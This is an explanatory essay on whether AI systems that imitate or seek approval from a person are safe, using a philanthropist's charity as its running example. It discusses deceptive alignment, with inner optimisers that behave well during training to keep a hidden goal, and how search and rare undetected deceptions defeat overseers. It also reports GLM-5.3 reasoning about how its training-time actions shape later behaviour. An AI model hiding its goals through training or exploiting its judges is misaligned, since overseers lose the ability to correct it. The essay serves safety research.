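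A model may learn how a person plans without learning the limit on how far ahead they plan. Suppose Rosa looks ten years ahead. She could fund clinics now and save 100 lives a year, or spend ten years gaining control of a country's health budget, which would save nobody in that time and 1,000 people a year afterwards. Over ten years, the clinics save 1,000 people and the bid for control saves none, so Rosa would choose the clinics. Over thirty years, the clinics save 3,000 and the bid for control saves 20,000, so a planner without her limit would seek control. Rosa never had that option on her old budget, so her files might not show which kind of planner the model had learned.

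Krueger is very unsure how much this matters. He acknowledges that small mistakes in an imitation may be harmless, and that builders could use a type of model that can't easily plan.

Krueger and Cohen discussed the argument in online comments. Krueger was worried about superhuman planning, which he thought was probably simpler to represent than human planning. Cohen replied that the data would immediately rule it out. A powerful planner would take over the world, or do something similarly drastic, to achieve almost any goal. The person in the data does nothing like that, so a good predictor would discard the hypothesis that the person plans that way.

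The arithmetic supports Cohen's view when the two kinds of planner predict different actions. Suppose a predictor initially assigns a thousand times more probability to Rosa being a perfect planner than a human one, because perfect planning is simpler. The human model gives each of her recorded decisions a probability of 0.5, and the perfect-planner model gives each one 0.01. Each decision then divides the perfect planner's advantage by 50. After ten decisions, the human model is about 10<sup>14</sup> times more likely.

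Krueger called this "a very good argument", but he was thinking of neural networks, which don't weigh explicit hypotheses. He suggested that they learn through a series of "aha" moments. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn a person's limits and habits, and the period in between could be dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter dispute two premises of this argument. The first is that some human actions are most simply described as optimal. They argue that if optimal planning involves taking over the world to make sure of success, no human has ever planned optimally, not even an author who spends hours on the wording of a paper. The second is that an imitator would act optimally in situations like those. They argue that a model that treated Rosa as human in most situations and as a perfect planner in a few would be more complicated than one that treated her as human throughout.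 They also doubt that training would settle on an explanation that was only slightly wrong, since an advanced algorithm would probably make any small change that improved the fit.

This is a good answer to the fear of a superhuman planner if training continues for long enough, but it doesn't address differences that never appear in the data. In the health budget example, both planners might predict every grant in Rosa's files equally well, so the data wouldn't change their relative probabilities. Cohen accepted in the comments that a predictor might keep giving significant probability to a human-like planner with a slightly wrong goal. He didn't think that would be an existential danger, but it could easily cost Rosa's charity a billion pounds.

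### Predicting someone and being someone

Yudkowsky warns that an imitator may be more capable than the person it imitates, because predicting behaviour can be harder than producing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each entry is a product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone can write "8,051, 83, 97" by multiplying 83 by 97. A model that has to predict the primes after seeing 8,051 must factor it, and factoring becomes far harder than multiplication as the numbers grow.

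Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people. If someone asks you to make up words, you can easily say "mongo", but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance beforehand would have to know you extraordinarily well. Predicting a person's mistakes is also harder than making them. An actress who guessed all of Rosa's mistakes could play her perfectly while being much less error-prone herself. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if systems trained to do it ended up thinking as humans do.

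The dispute is about what a real model will learn. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks that training on human text must stop improving a model once it reaches human ability. One critic points out that a model with limited resources would waste them by trying to predict random errors. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them. If Rosa always trusts surgeons too much, a model might predict this with the least computation by simulating her with the same excessive trust.

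Another reply uses a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Winning every game requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games by guessing, so that score is no evidence of being able to break it. Similarly, a model might predict Rosa well enough to be useful while falling far short of the accuracy that would require superhuman abilities.

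Wyeth uses sampling to explain why prediction is harder than simulation. Suppose a program behaves like Rosa, including her changing moods. Running it once gives one decision she might make, which is a *sample*. To predict her next decision, the program must also use her last ten, because they contain clues about her mood. If she had a one in two chance of making each of those ten decisions, only about one run in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 would reproduce them all. Collecting 100 matching runs, to see what she tends to do next, would take about 100,000 runs. More efficient methods exist, but they also tend to work less well as the number of possibilities grows.

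Training usually needs these probabilities. If the copy wrote one letter and Rosa had written another, the difference would not show whether she might well have written the copy's letter. An imitator therefore has a harder job than a simulation of Rosa. Wyeth adds that even if something much more capable than Rosa developed inside the imitator to do that job, it isn't clear that such a thing would have any long-term goal besides prediction.

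The difference disappears for a deterministic agent, which always does the same thing in the same state. If the program knows the state, a single run gives both the sample and the prediction, so a clever actress would have no advantage over a plain simulation. This partly motivates Wyeth's plan to train imitators on brain recordings.

Rosa's brain is noisy and chaotic, so no recording would make her completely predictable. But many of her decisions probably don't depend on the noise. If she has already decided to fund a clinic, a good recording might make that decision almost certain to predict correctly, while an unusual remark in the letter would be much harder to predict. The builders could then reduce the pressure on the copy to become a superhuman predictor by not training it to match details of her wording that don't affect her grants.

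### From predicting to wanting

A very capable predictor need not have any goals outside its task. Cohen and Hutter examine a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that such a predictor would still seek power. He argues that very accurate prediction sometimes requires a system to decide what to think about, and that those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and all its resources, so he concludes that the part of the system that directs its attention will realise this and try to take control.

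Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. Making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and the prediction may be finished before a plan to take over the world could help. More importantly, the part that directs attention needs some model of what its choices affect. That could be only the computation, which ends when the prediction comes out, or it could also include a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world.

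A system that compares possible choices needs a rule for working out what would follow from each, including the ones it never makes. The system must already know a lot about Earth to predict people, but that knowledge doesn't by itself supply such a rule, so the larger model has to add one. Nothing in the system's past supports the addition, because its internal choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation. A hardware flaw might in principle let it influence the world, but engineers build computers to prevent this, and the system would have no reason to look for such a flaw before the first accident.

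This fits a model trained once on Rosa's old files, but it fits less well if the builders use DAgger or keep training the copy while it does the job. The data would then show the copy's past grants changing the next year's applications. A system trained on that data would have some evidence that its outputs affect the world, though this evidence would not by itself give it a goal.

Yudkowsky also argues that a model able to simulate a person making plans must contain a part that can plan, and that this part will discover the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine only produces a plan. To predict what Rosa will write to a health minister, the copy may work out how she could win the minister over, but working that out doesn't carry out the plan. Something else would have to connect the plan to real actions, and the argument gives no reason to expect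 that. The trustees will connect the copy's decisions to real money, but those decisions are its predictions of what Rosa would do, not every plan it considers while making them.

In Gwern Branwen's fictional version, a text predictor comes to believe that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for a predictor to believe this unless someone had given it the start of such a story. Even then, they argue, it would be imitating a human author, who could describe a successful takeover in general terms but couldn't write a plan that would work. This seems right about takeovers, but a copy of Rosa that mistook itself for the hero of a novel about a ruthless philanthropist could do a lot of damage with plans that any novelist could write.

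### Hypotheses about other agents

Cohen and Hutter present an argument by Christiano that a predictor could be manipulated through its explanations of where its data comes from. A good predictor has to consider many possible explanations and favour simple ones that fit. One possible explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe produced the data. On this explanation, the beings guess that a predictor somewhere is modelling exactly such data, so they broadcast it accurately until the predictor gives more weight to them as the source. At a critical moment they broadcast a deliberate error, which leads the predictor to do something that serves their interests.

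In Rosa's case, the predictor would assign some probability to the hypothesis that her decisions come from such beings. This hypothesis would fit all her files, because the beings would have chosen to reproduce them. On the day a government offered a billion pounds, the predictor would predict whatever the beings wanted. This would happen even if the beings didn't exist, as long as the predictor gave the hypothesis enough weight.

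Christiano thinks this could be true of the AI systems people will build, but he doesn't think it is likely. The argument works only if the beings are a simple explanation. Cohen and Hutter argue that they are not, based on a comparison of what different explanations have to specify.

| Where the data comes from | What the explanation must specify |
|---|---|
| Earth | How Earth works, and where on it the data comes from |
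| An important world that someone could exploit | What makes a world important and exploitable, which of these worlds is Earth, and where on Earth the data comes from |
| Beings who broadcast from such worlds | A universe with beings who would do this, which world they picked, and where in it the data comes from |

The beings would have to pick Earth, and Rosa's desk on it, from all the worlds and places that might be worth exploiting. That choice takes as much information as the predictor would need to specify the place directly. Cohen and Hutter think the intuition behind Christiano's argument goes wrong here. He suggests that the complexity of saying where the data comes from leaves room for a better explanation, but the beings face the same difficulty.

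The remaining dispute is about which description is shorter. Suppose it takes 50 bits of information to define an important and exploitable world, and 80 bits to describe a universe whose inhabitants would broadcast from such worlds. Each extra bit halves the initial probability, so the explanation with these beings is 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, times less likely than the one without them. If the two lengths were swapped, it would be more likely by the same factor. Nobody has measured either length, but Cohen and Hutter seem to have the stronger argument. The beings must be both intelligent and willing to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never check. And if they were the simpler explanation, we ought to believe that something similar was producing everything we see.

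The argument is hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't list universes and compare their lengths. It applies more directly to the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which keeps an explicit set of models. But as long as the true model of Rosa is among those the imitator considers plausible, a treacherous model can't on its own get a disastrous grant approved, and the imitator will probably ask her.

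### An imitator that hides its goal

In *deceptive alignment*, an inner optimiser behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal. Cohen and Hutter set out how this could happen in an imitator:

1. A neural network might learn to imitate Rosa by simply working out what she would do.
2. It might instead contain an inner optimiser that knows it is part of a program on a computer, that training changes the program's numbers to match Rosa better, and that after training its choices will affect the world.
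3. The inner optimiser has some goal, and training might alter it. So it gives Rosa's answers during training to keep the goal intact.
4. Once training is over, it pursues the goal.

Both networks would predict the training data equally well, so we couldn't tell them apart by any score on that data. Cohen and Hutter adapted this idea from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who used examples from reinforcement learning and claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen.

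They question whether an imitator would form the beliefs in the second step. Predicting Rosa depends only on the computation that produces the current prediction. An inner optimiser could predict her perfectly while assuming that its world ends when the prediction comes out. It also doesn't need to think of a later version of the network as itself, and without that belief it would have less reason to make sacrifices now for that version's benefit.

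Their other reply is about how training changes the network. One part of the network must work out what Rosa would do, and the inner optimiser must decide whether to let that answer through. During training it always does, and Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that". The numbers that make up the inner optimiser would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions to Rosa's usual habits, so training should gradually repurpose them. The inner optimiser can't prevent this, because its only safe action is to approve every answer, which gives it no control over how training changes its numbers.

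If the two parts share some numbers, Cohen and Hutter expect the same result, but more slowly. They compare this to a network trained to name both the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If training stops including recordings, the network gradually gets worse at naming artists, because training keeps adjusting the shared numbers for pictures alone. They admit this reply isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

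One possible gap is that training may put almost no pressure on a part that always does the same thing. Suppose the inner optimiser controls a gate that multiplies Rosa's answer by 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z is a number it sets. At z = 10, the gate is 0.99995, and a small increase in z changes the gate by only about 0.00005 times that increase. Training would then barely change the parameters that determine z, and the inner optimiser might last a long time without doing anything clever. But many training methods slowly shrink parameters that contribute too little to performance, which would gradually remove it. The gap also only helps an inner optimiser that already exists, and doesn't explain why training would produce one.

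Krueger's dangerous period looks less alarming for the same reason. To do harm, a network that first learned to plan without human limits would have to act before the rest of its training corrected it, or find a way to resist the correction. The trustees could reduce the danger of it acting early by not giving a half-trained copy any money.

### Extinction and one person's values

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right on every point, they have shown much less than the trustees need. A copy would not threaten humanity if it spent the whole budget on Rosa's old university, stopped funding contraception, or bought a thousand useless scanners from a persuasive salesman. Some human might do any of these things, so showing that an imitator would behave like a human does not rule them out.

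Some of their replies still apply. If training tends to remove inner optimisers that do no useful work, it should remove them whether their aims are modest or include taking over the world. The trustees could then worry less about a hidden agent and more about ordinary errors, such as a copy that has learned to look for site visits. But training would keep an inner planner that helps to predict Rosa, because the copy has to reproduce her planning. If that planner had learned a goal slightly different from hers, and the difference never showed in her files, training would not correct it.

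The argument also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in new situations. Cohen and Hutter say an advanced imitator will "likely imitate humans well", but they don't show how far beyond its training this holds. It may not have to hold very far to avoid extinction, since an imitator would have to misjudge people very badly to think they would let everyone die. Keeping Rosa's values requires much finer accuracy. Copies of people often lose that accuracy when the questions change, even without any hidden goal, and small errors can compound.

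Wyeth, who relies on the paper for part of his plan, doubts its general conclusion. He suspects that training very large neural networks to imitate people is not safe by default, and claims only that some safe method should exist. He also thinks that making an imitator generalise properly looks more like an ordinary machine-learning problem than a philosophical puzzle. That would help the trustees if researchers could solve the problem before the trustees needed the copy.

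Cohen and Hutter also exclude from their conclusion AI systems that plan over long periods and are trained to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. They consider these systems a serious danger to humanity and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. So before using a finding about a language model as evidence about imitators, one has to know how its developers trained it.

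### What GLM-5.3 shows about imitators

In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a finding that sounds much like the second step of deceptive alignment. The finding was about GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

GLM-5.3 is far from a pure imitator. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. The company's documentation describes reinforcement learning on long tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. Automatic checkers gave the model a reward if it succeeded and none if it failed. Z.ai also examined the model's attempts for shortcuts that could earn the reward without doing the work, and closed them. On one set of difficult computer-terminal tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3, compared with 4.6 for GLM-5.2.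 An outside analysis, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, also concludes that reinforcement learning dominated the training and that copying other companies' model outputs was not the main factor.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in its reasoning during standard tests, the model occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers, who noticed this while reading records of the reasoning, hadn't tried to provoke it. They call it *update-aware reasoning*. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes examples in which the model wrote that "dishonest hacks could poison training data" and reasoned that training must not reinforce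 resistance to being shut down.

In these cases, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals would need the same kind of reasoning to protect them. Højmark and Newman find the pattern worrying because such a model could behave well in training, keep its goals and act on them later.

Their best guess is that it grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to think about how a test works and what it rewards. OpenAI similarly reports that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving abilities, one of its models sometimes reasoned about tests and rewards so elaborately that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. If this explanation is right, the finding supports Cohen and Hutter's distinction between imitators and systems trained to succeed. Thinking about what gets rewarded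 helps a model earn rewards, but it helps a model predict Rosa only if she has such thoughts herself.

However, the explanation is only a guess, and the finding does weaken their reply that an imitator would have little reason to believe that its outputs change its later behaviour. The text that language models learn from includes many descriptions of how developers train them, and GLM-5.3 evidently applied such knowledge to its own position without prompting. A pure imitator could have read the same descriptions, so it might need only a small change to apply them to itself too. Researchers could look for that change by giving the same tests to GLM-5.3's base model, as far as it can do them, and to versions from different stages of training.

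Even if the base model reasoned this way, that wouldn't show it had a hidden goal. It might be predicting what an AI in a story would think, or what a safety researcher would write. GLM-5.3 also reasoned this way only occasionally, and openly, whereas the kind of inner optimiser the argument describes would have to hide its aim throughout training.

The finding matters more directly to the trustees because they probably wouldn't build a pure imitator. The cheapest way to copy Rosa is to train an existing language model further on her files. Cohen and colleagues describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning systems that developers keep close to a predictive base. If the trustees started with a model like GLM-5.3, a few thousand grant decisions might teach it to sound like Rosa while leaving its reasoning about training largely intact. It could even conclude that agreeing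 with her during training was the best way to keep an aim it already had. The trustees would be safer starting from a model trained only to predict, and searching its reasoning for such thoughts at every stage. Højmark and Newman urge developers to do the same and to publish what they find, because checking the finished model could be too late.

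## Imitating the people who oversee or approve an AI's actions

Instead of having a copy of Rosa make the grants, the trustees could have a more capable AI run the fund and do only what the copy approves of. Or they could define the AI's goal as whatever Rosa would decide after long thought. Paul Christiano has developed several plans of this kind since 2012, and the later ones require much less of the copy than the first.

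### A goal chosen by a modelled person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes a goal for a powerful AI without listing what people value. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining what is good by specifying a way to find out.

Under this definition, the builders first record how a person responds to many inputs and take the simplest model that fits the record. They then imagine the modelled person in a favourable environment, with enormous computing power and plenty of time. The AI's goal is whatever values this person finally settles on. In principle, someone could write this procedure as a program that scores possible futures. The program would take far too long to run, so the AI would have to reason about its output, much as mathematicians can prove things about numbers too large to write down.

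Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

Applied to Rosa, the definition would turn the reflection standard into a formula. It also needs an extremely faithful copy of her. The modelled Rosa might think for centuries with tools that no one has ever used, and the trustees would have nothing to compare her conclusions with. Christiano later acknowledged that so much reflection might change a person's priorities. The modelled Rosa might stop caring about the real world, or become convinced, more or less correctly, that she was living in a simulation.

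Someone might also object that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of Rosa would be useless. Christiano replies in *What is paul-boxing?* that fragility makes a person easier to specify. If small errors in a model lead to bad predictions, a record of the person's behaviour will quickly rule out the wrong models. This works only for errors that affect what Rosa does while someone is recording her, so it doesn't help with an error that would appear only after a century of solitary thought.

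His other reply is that the model only has to be good enough to point to a person's values, through an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", and to recommend asking people when the time comes. It should not have to contain those values itself. His later plans rely heavily on this idea.

### Doing what a person would approve of

In 2014 Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*. The agent predicts how highly a particular person, the *approver*, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

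This is close to the endorsement standard. If Rosa is the approver, the agent needs to predict what she would say about today's application after a few hours at her desk, not what she would conclude after a thousand years. Her judgment of today's application is much more like the decisions in her files.

The ratings have to show how bad a mistake would be as well as which action is best. Christiano's example is a bridge that might collapse, but the same problem could arise when buying vaccines. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a batch is contaminated, and expects Rosa to know whether it is. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, buying the batch has an expected rating of 0.99 and testing it first has 0.01, so the agent buys it. If she instead rates buying a safe batch 1, testing 0.9 and buying a contaminated batch −100, buying has an expected rating of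 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 and testing has 0.9, so the agent tests the batch. A model that had learned only which action Rosa prefers would not capture how bad she thinks it is to buy a contaminated batch.

Christiano expects such an agent to fail only mildly. If Rosa was tired and rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work, but it would not energetically pursue a distorted version of her goals. His essay *Act based agents* adds that an AI with only the vaguest understanding of people could guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano describes good enough behaviour as a "massive crater" with the right behaviour at its centre. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will eventually lead it to the centre.

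The crater example is a good argument about gross harms, which nearly everyone disapproves of. It's less reassuring about choices where Rosa's views differ from other people's, unless the agent can tell that it doesn't know her view and she is available to ask. The essay also accepts that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, so the users have to be wise.

Steven Byrnes discusses another attraction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI that tries to get a high rating in the future might brainwash the person giving the rating. An AI that asks what the person would think of its plan now should reject brainwashing, because the person hasn't been brainwashed yet and would be appalled. Byrnes compares this to someone who is proud of being honest and admires a friend who values honesty. Tricking the friend into believing they are honest might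 win them real praise later, but when they imagine the friend's reaction to the plan, the friend disapproves.

But no one can show every plan to the real Rosa. Byrnes estimates that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so it would have to consult a learned substitute for her. He asks what happens when the substitute and the real person disagree, and says he has no solution. The substitute would also have to judge plans containing ideas Rosa has never heard of.

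### Helping the approver with earlier copies

Christiano's response to the approver's limits is to give them more and more help. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, sets out the simplest version. Let H be a person and M a model. Amp(M) means H answering a question with M's help. The builders train M to imitate Amp(M), which gives H a better assistant and so improves Amp(M), and then train M to imitate the improved version. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the series of assistants as

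A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where "distil" means to train a faster, automatic version of the person and their assistants working together.

Suppose a government offers the charity a billion pounds for hospitals. The first assistants have learned to answer short questions that Rosa can answer alone, such as whether a district can afford its nurses. She splits the decision about the offer into ten such questions and combines the answers. The next assistants learn to do what Rosa did with ten helpers, so each can handle a question ten times as complex. After three rounds, one decision draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 pieces of work, each simple enough for Rosa to do herself.

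If training were perfect and never ended, M would match an endless tree of people who consult one another. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Hubinger thinks it has a reasonable chance of being safe because it contains only people, and the builders can choose them and tell them how to work.

But a group of good people can do something none of them would approve of. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following written rules. The room may understand Chinese, but the man can't use Chinese to order the meal he wants. Similarly, a thousand copies of Rosa might each add up one column of figures correctly and together approve a plan that would horrify her. Her values affect the result only if some of the copies understand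 what the plan does.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thinks systems go wrong when something inside them searches hard for the wrong thing, so he wants to begin with assistants that do no such search and combine them without introducing any. This plan depends on people being able to split difficult thinking into parts they understand, and he hoped experiments would settle whether they can.

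Simple mistakes add up too. If each of the 1,111 pieces of work has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of no serious errors is 0.999<sup>1,111</sup>, or about 33%. Christiano's plan therefore includes ways to combine unreliable answers into reliable ones. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a majority of eleven independent answers is right about 99% of the time. But copies of one model are not independent, and if they all share Rosa's excessive trust in surgeons, all eleven will make the same mistake.

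### Why Christiano moved from imitation to approval

The builders can also train M to give answers that the person and their assistants would rate highly, rather than to imitate the answers they would give.

| | Amplification by imitation | Amplification by approval |
|---|---|---|
| M learns to produce | The answer the helped person would give | The answer the helped person would rate highest |
| Perfect training leads to | HCH | Something much harder to describe |
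| Main weakness | M may be unable to do what it imitates | M may find answers that deserve a low rating but get a high one |

Christiano and Ought, an organisation that studied how people can split up tasks, both moved from imitation towards approval. One reason was the problem of the block-stacking robot, which failed when it imitated a person as closely as it could. Christiano had mainly been thinking of a model that tries to imitate a person with many assistants, who together will often do things the model can't. If the model is trained on approval ratings instead, it can find its own way to do the task.

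He also thinks a competitive AI must be able to consider many possible actions and choose the one that scores highest. If so, it needs a reliable judge no matter how its builders train it.

Finally, imitation loses details. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, considers the objection that this loss might be tolerable for one round but not for a hundred. If each round lost 1% of what mattered, about 37% would be left after a hundred. The FAQ answers that imitation mainly gets each new assistant started. Most of the confidence in the assistant's behaviour is supposed to come from later training, in which the person and the earlier assistants rate its actions, question it about its reasons and look for situations where it fails.

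Overseers can't examine every action thoroughly, so they pick some at random and punish any deception severely. If they examine 1% of actions and always recognise deception when they look, deceiving them stops being worthwhile once the penalty is more than 99 times the gain from getting away with it. If they recognise only half of the deceptions they examine, the penalty has to be more than 199 times the gain. No penalty is large enough to deter a kind of deception they never recognise.

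Hubinger prefers imitation because we know its target. With approval, the tree contains both people and models optimized for people's approval, and he thinks people are easy to fool. One reply is that imitation may not avoid this problem. If the people in the tree solve hard problems by searching for the answer that looks best to them, a perfect imitation of the tree will do the same search.

### How good the copies need to be

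One reader of the FAQ argued that the plan's first assistants already need something close to uploading. These assistants are supposed to do what a person would do without losing anything important that the person values. Since human values are complicated, the reader thought this would require a human-like mind running on a computer. But if we had such minds, a trusted team of them could run at high speed, prevent dangerous AI and work out what to do next, leaving little need for the later rounds.

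Christiano replied that the plan needs nothing like uploading. The first assistants could come from ordinary training on ratings, perhaps combined with imitation, and would be better than people at some things and worse at others. He agreed that describing them as behaving "as H would have behaved" was sloppy. They would not contain most of the person's values, but would try to help the person get what they want, learning what that was as they went along. The reader then asked whether this would leave one living person to answer every question about values.

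In the trustees' case, Rosa, the person who answers the assistant's questions, is about to retire. While she can still answer them, an assistant that stores "whatever Rosa wants" instead of her values doesn't need to be much like her. After she retires, the answers will have to come from someone else or from a copy of Rosa, and the copy would need to be much more faithful to her than the assistant.

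Yudkowsky's doubts are about less exact imitations. The idea of an exact imitation of a good person excited him because it would avoid a serious problem with training for results. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A system trained only to produce working programs could produce ones that also do something hidden, but an exact imitation of an honest programmer would not.

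According to Yudkowsky, how much of this protection survives depends on the kind of error:

- If the imitation is exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent, nearly all of it survives.
- If all we know is that the imitation's outputs are numerically close to the person's, very little survives against a clever adversary, since a tiny change can do great harm.
- If all we know is that people can't tell the imitation from the person, it could still do anything harmful that people can't detect.

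Yudkowsky's warning that an imitator may have to be more capable than the person it imitates applies here too. Imitating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference would be harder than beating him. An AI that can imitate people accurately enough for the plan might therefore already be dangerous, and the builders would need some other way to make it safe. The plan then adds imitations of groups of imitations. Yudkowsky would want evidence that these copies of copies keep the original people's goodness, and he saw none.

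Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible, but said his plan doesn't depend on it. His assistants could "mess up all over the place" as long as they weren't working towards something harmful. To ensure this, he relies on overseers who can tell when an action has a hidden purpose, and on training that prevents rare disasters. He called both hard problems, and said he would largely accept that the plan was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible to solve.

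Christiano wants each assistant to be helpful, avoid catastrophe, and be *corrigible*, which here means that it checks whether it is really helping and welcomes correction. He doesn't claim that poor copies preserve a person's values. He suspects that corrigibility is much simpler than a full set of human values, and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more corrigible. The FAQ compares such an agent to a person who cares about the truth and knows they have blind spots, so their beliefs tend to improve.

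Suppose each round adds one unit of damage to an assistant's willingness to accept correction. Without repairs, a hundred rounds add a hundred units. If the assistants and overseers repair half of all the damage at the end of each round, the amount left never exceeds one unit. But this limit holds only if the damage doesn't affect their ability to make repairs. A copy that has become slightly less willing to hear that it is wrong may repair less in the next round, and then the damage can grow. Christiano regards the limited understanding of corrigibility as one of the most important gaps in his plan.

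One participant in the debate imagined people trying to be safe assistants to aliens. This person first thought we would need to know countless details of alien life to avoid a disaster, but later came to think that there are few ways to cause a species' extinction and that most are easy to recognise. Human assistants might choose terrible presents for the aliens without killing them. Rosa's trustees could probably get an assistant that avoided the equivalent of extinction in this way, but they also want to avoid spending a billion pounds on terrible presents.

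### How human-like a safe AI's motives need to be

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, made a related case in a December 2025 talk based on his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He was answering the argument that AIs built with current methods will have alien motives, so a superintelligent one will create a world people would find worthless.

He thinks this argument assumes that an AI will become dictator of the universe. If it did, even a small error in its values might be disastrous, because it would search for the most extreme ways to satisfy them. He would not trust a human in that role either. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people handle the next step. Such an AI could refuse to take part in something immoral, as a conscientious objector does, and still let people shut it down or retrain it.

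An AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some situations, but not necessarily in the ones that matter, and the strange behaviour may not be a bid for power. Carlsmith gives the example of image classifiers, which can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. No person would make that mistake, yet the classifiers handle many unfamiliar pictures well. There is a well-known argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but he says nobody has given a comparable argument about slightly imperfect corrigibility.

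He still finds it frightening to build powerful minds that nobody understands, and says researchers need to know much more about how AIs behave in new situations. He suggests changing one thing at a time. If the developers had a brain emulation, they should get to know it well before giving it an important job, and should not give it a drug to make it smarter on the day it starts. The trustees could likewise test a copy of Rosa thoroughly and then increase its budget without also retraining it.

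An audience member raised a case that Carlsmith agreed was hard. A classifier may do well on naturally occurring pictures, but a system that searches for the picture the classifier rates most highly may find one that looks like nonsense. Similarly, two people who agree about every ordinary choice can disagree completely about a strange option that one of them finds after a long search.

Carlsmith hopes that AIs can treat some rules as filters. An honest person rejects lies, but doesn't search for the most honest sentence possible. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty will reject slightly different sentences, and probably neither person will be dangerous. But if an AI is also pursuing a long-term goal, it may search for actions that the filter fails to block, so the filter has to cover the nearby alternatives as well. Rosa's disapproval could serve as such a filter for ordinary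 applications. It is riskier to have an AI look for whatever she would rate highest.

### Searching for what a judge will approve of

Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 projects whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A copy of Rosa rates each project, and each rating equals the project's true value plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve.

With a perfect judge, the AI would choose the best project, whose value would be about 3.2 on average. The imperfect ratings have a standard deviation of √(1<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>) = √2, so the highest is about 3.2 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the ratings, so the chosen project is worth, on average, half its rating, or about 2.3. The trustees, expecting 4.6, would be disappointed, but they would still do much better than by choosing at random.

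The result depends on how often very large errors occur. They are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution than under a bell curve. If the copy's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example with very heavy tails, the highest of 1,000 ratings will typically be in the hundreds. Almost all of that rating is error, because the search has chosen the project that the copy overrates most, and the project's true value is less than 0.01 above average.

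The same thing can happen to a judge who is almost always right. Suppose one project in 1,000 has a feature, such as a certain kind of moving letter, that makes the copy rate that project above all others. The table shows what happens as the AI considers more projects.

| Projects considered | Value of the choice, perfect judge | Value of the choice, bell-curve errors | Chance of finding a project with the misleading feature |
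|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | Over 99.9% |

More searching always helps when the judge's errors follow a bell curve. But if a rare feature fools the judge, an AI that searches through 10,000 projects will almost certainly choose one with that feature.

This is why an imitated judge needs to be more faithful than an imitated decision-maker. If a copy of Rosa decides on applications as they arrive, and one in 1,000 has the misleading feature, the copy makes that mistake about once in 1,000 decisions. But if another system searches for what the copy will approve of, the copy can make the mistake nearly every time. The searcher might be the AI that runs the fund, the procedure that trains that AI, or an applicant's AI. Even a perfect copy wouldn't remove the danger, since the real Rosa might fall for the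 same letter. Dai's worry about the safety of human judgement applies to approvers too.

### How well learned judges hold up

Developers already train language models with learned judges. A *reward model* predicts which answers people would prefer, and its ratings serve as rewards. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested such models on new prompts from real users. The reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on an earlier benchmark. Some of the drop is because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, which is harder.

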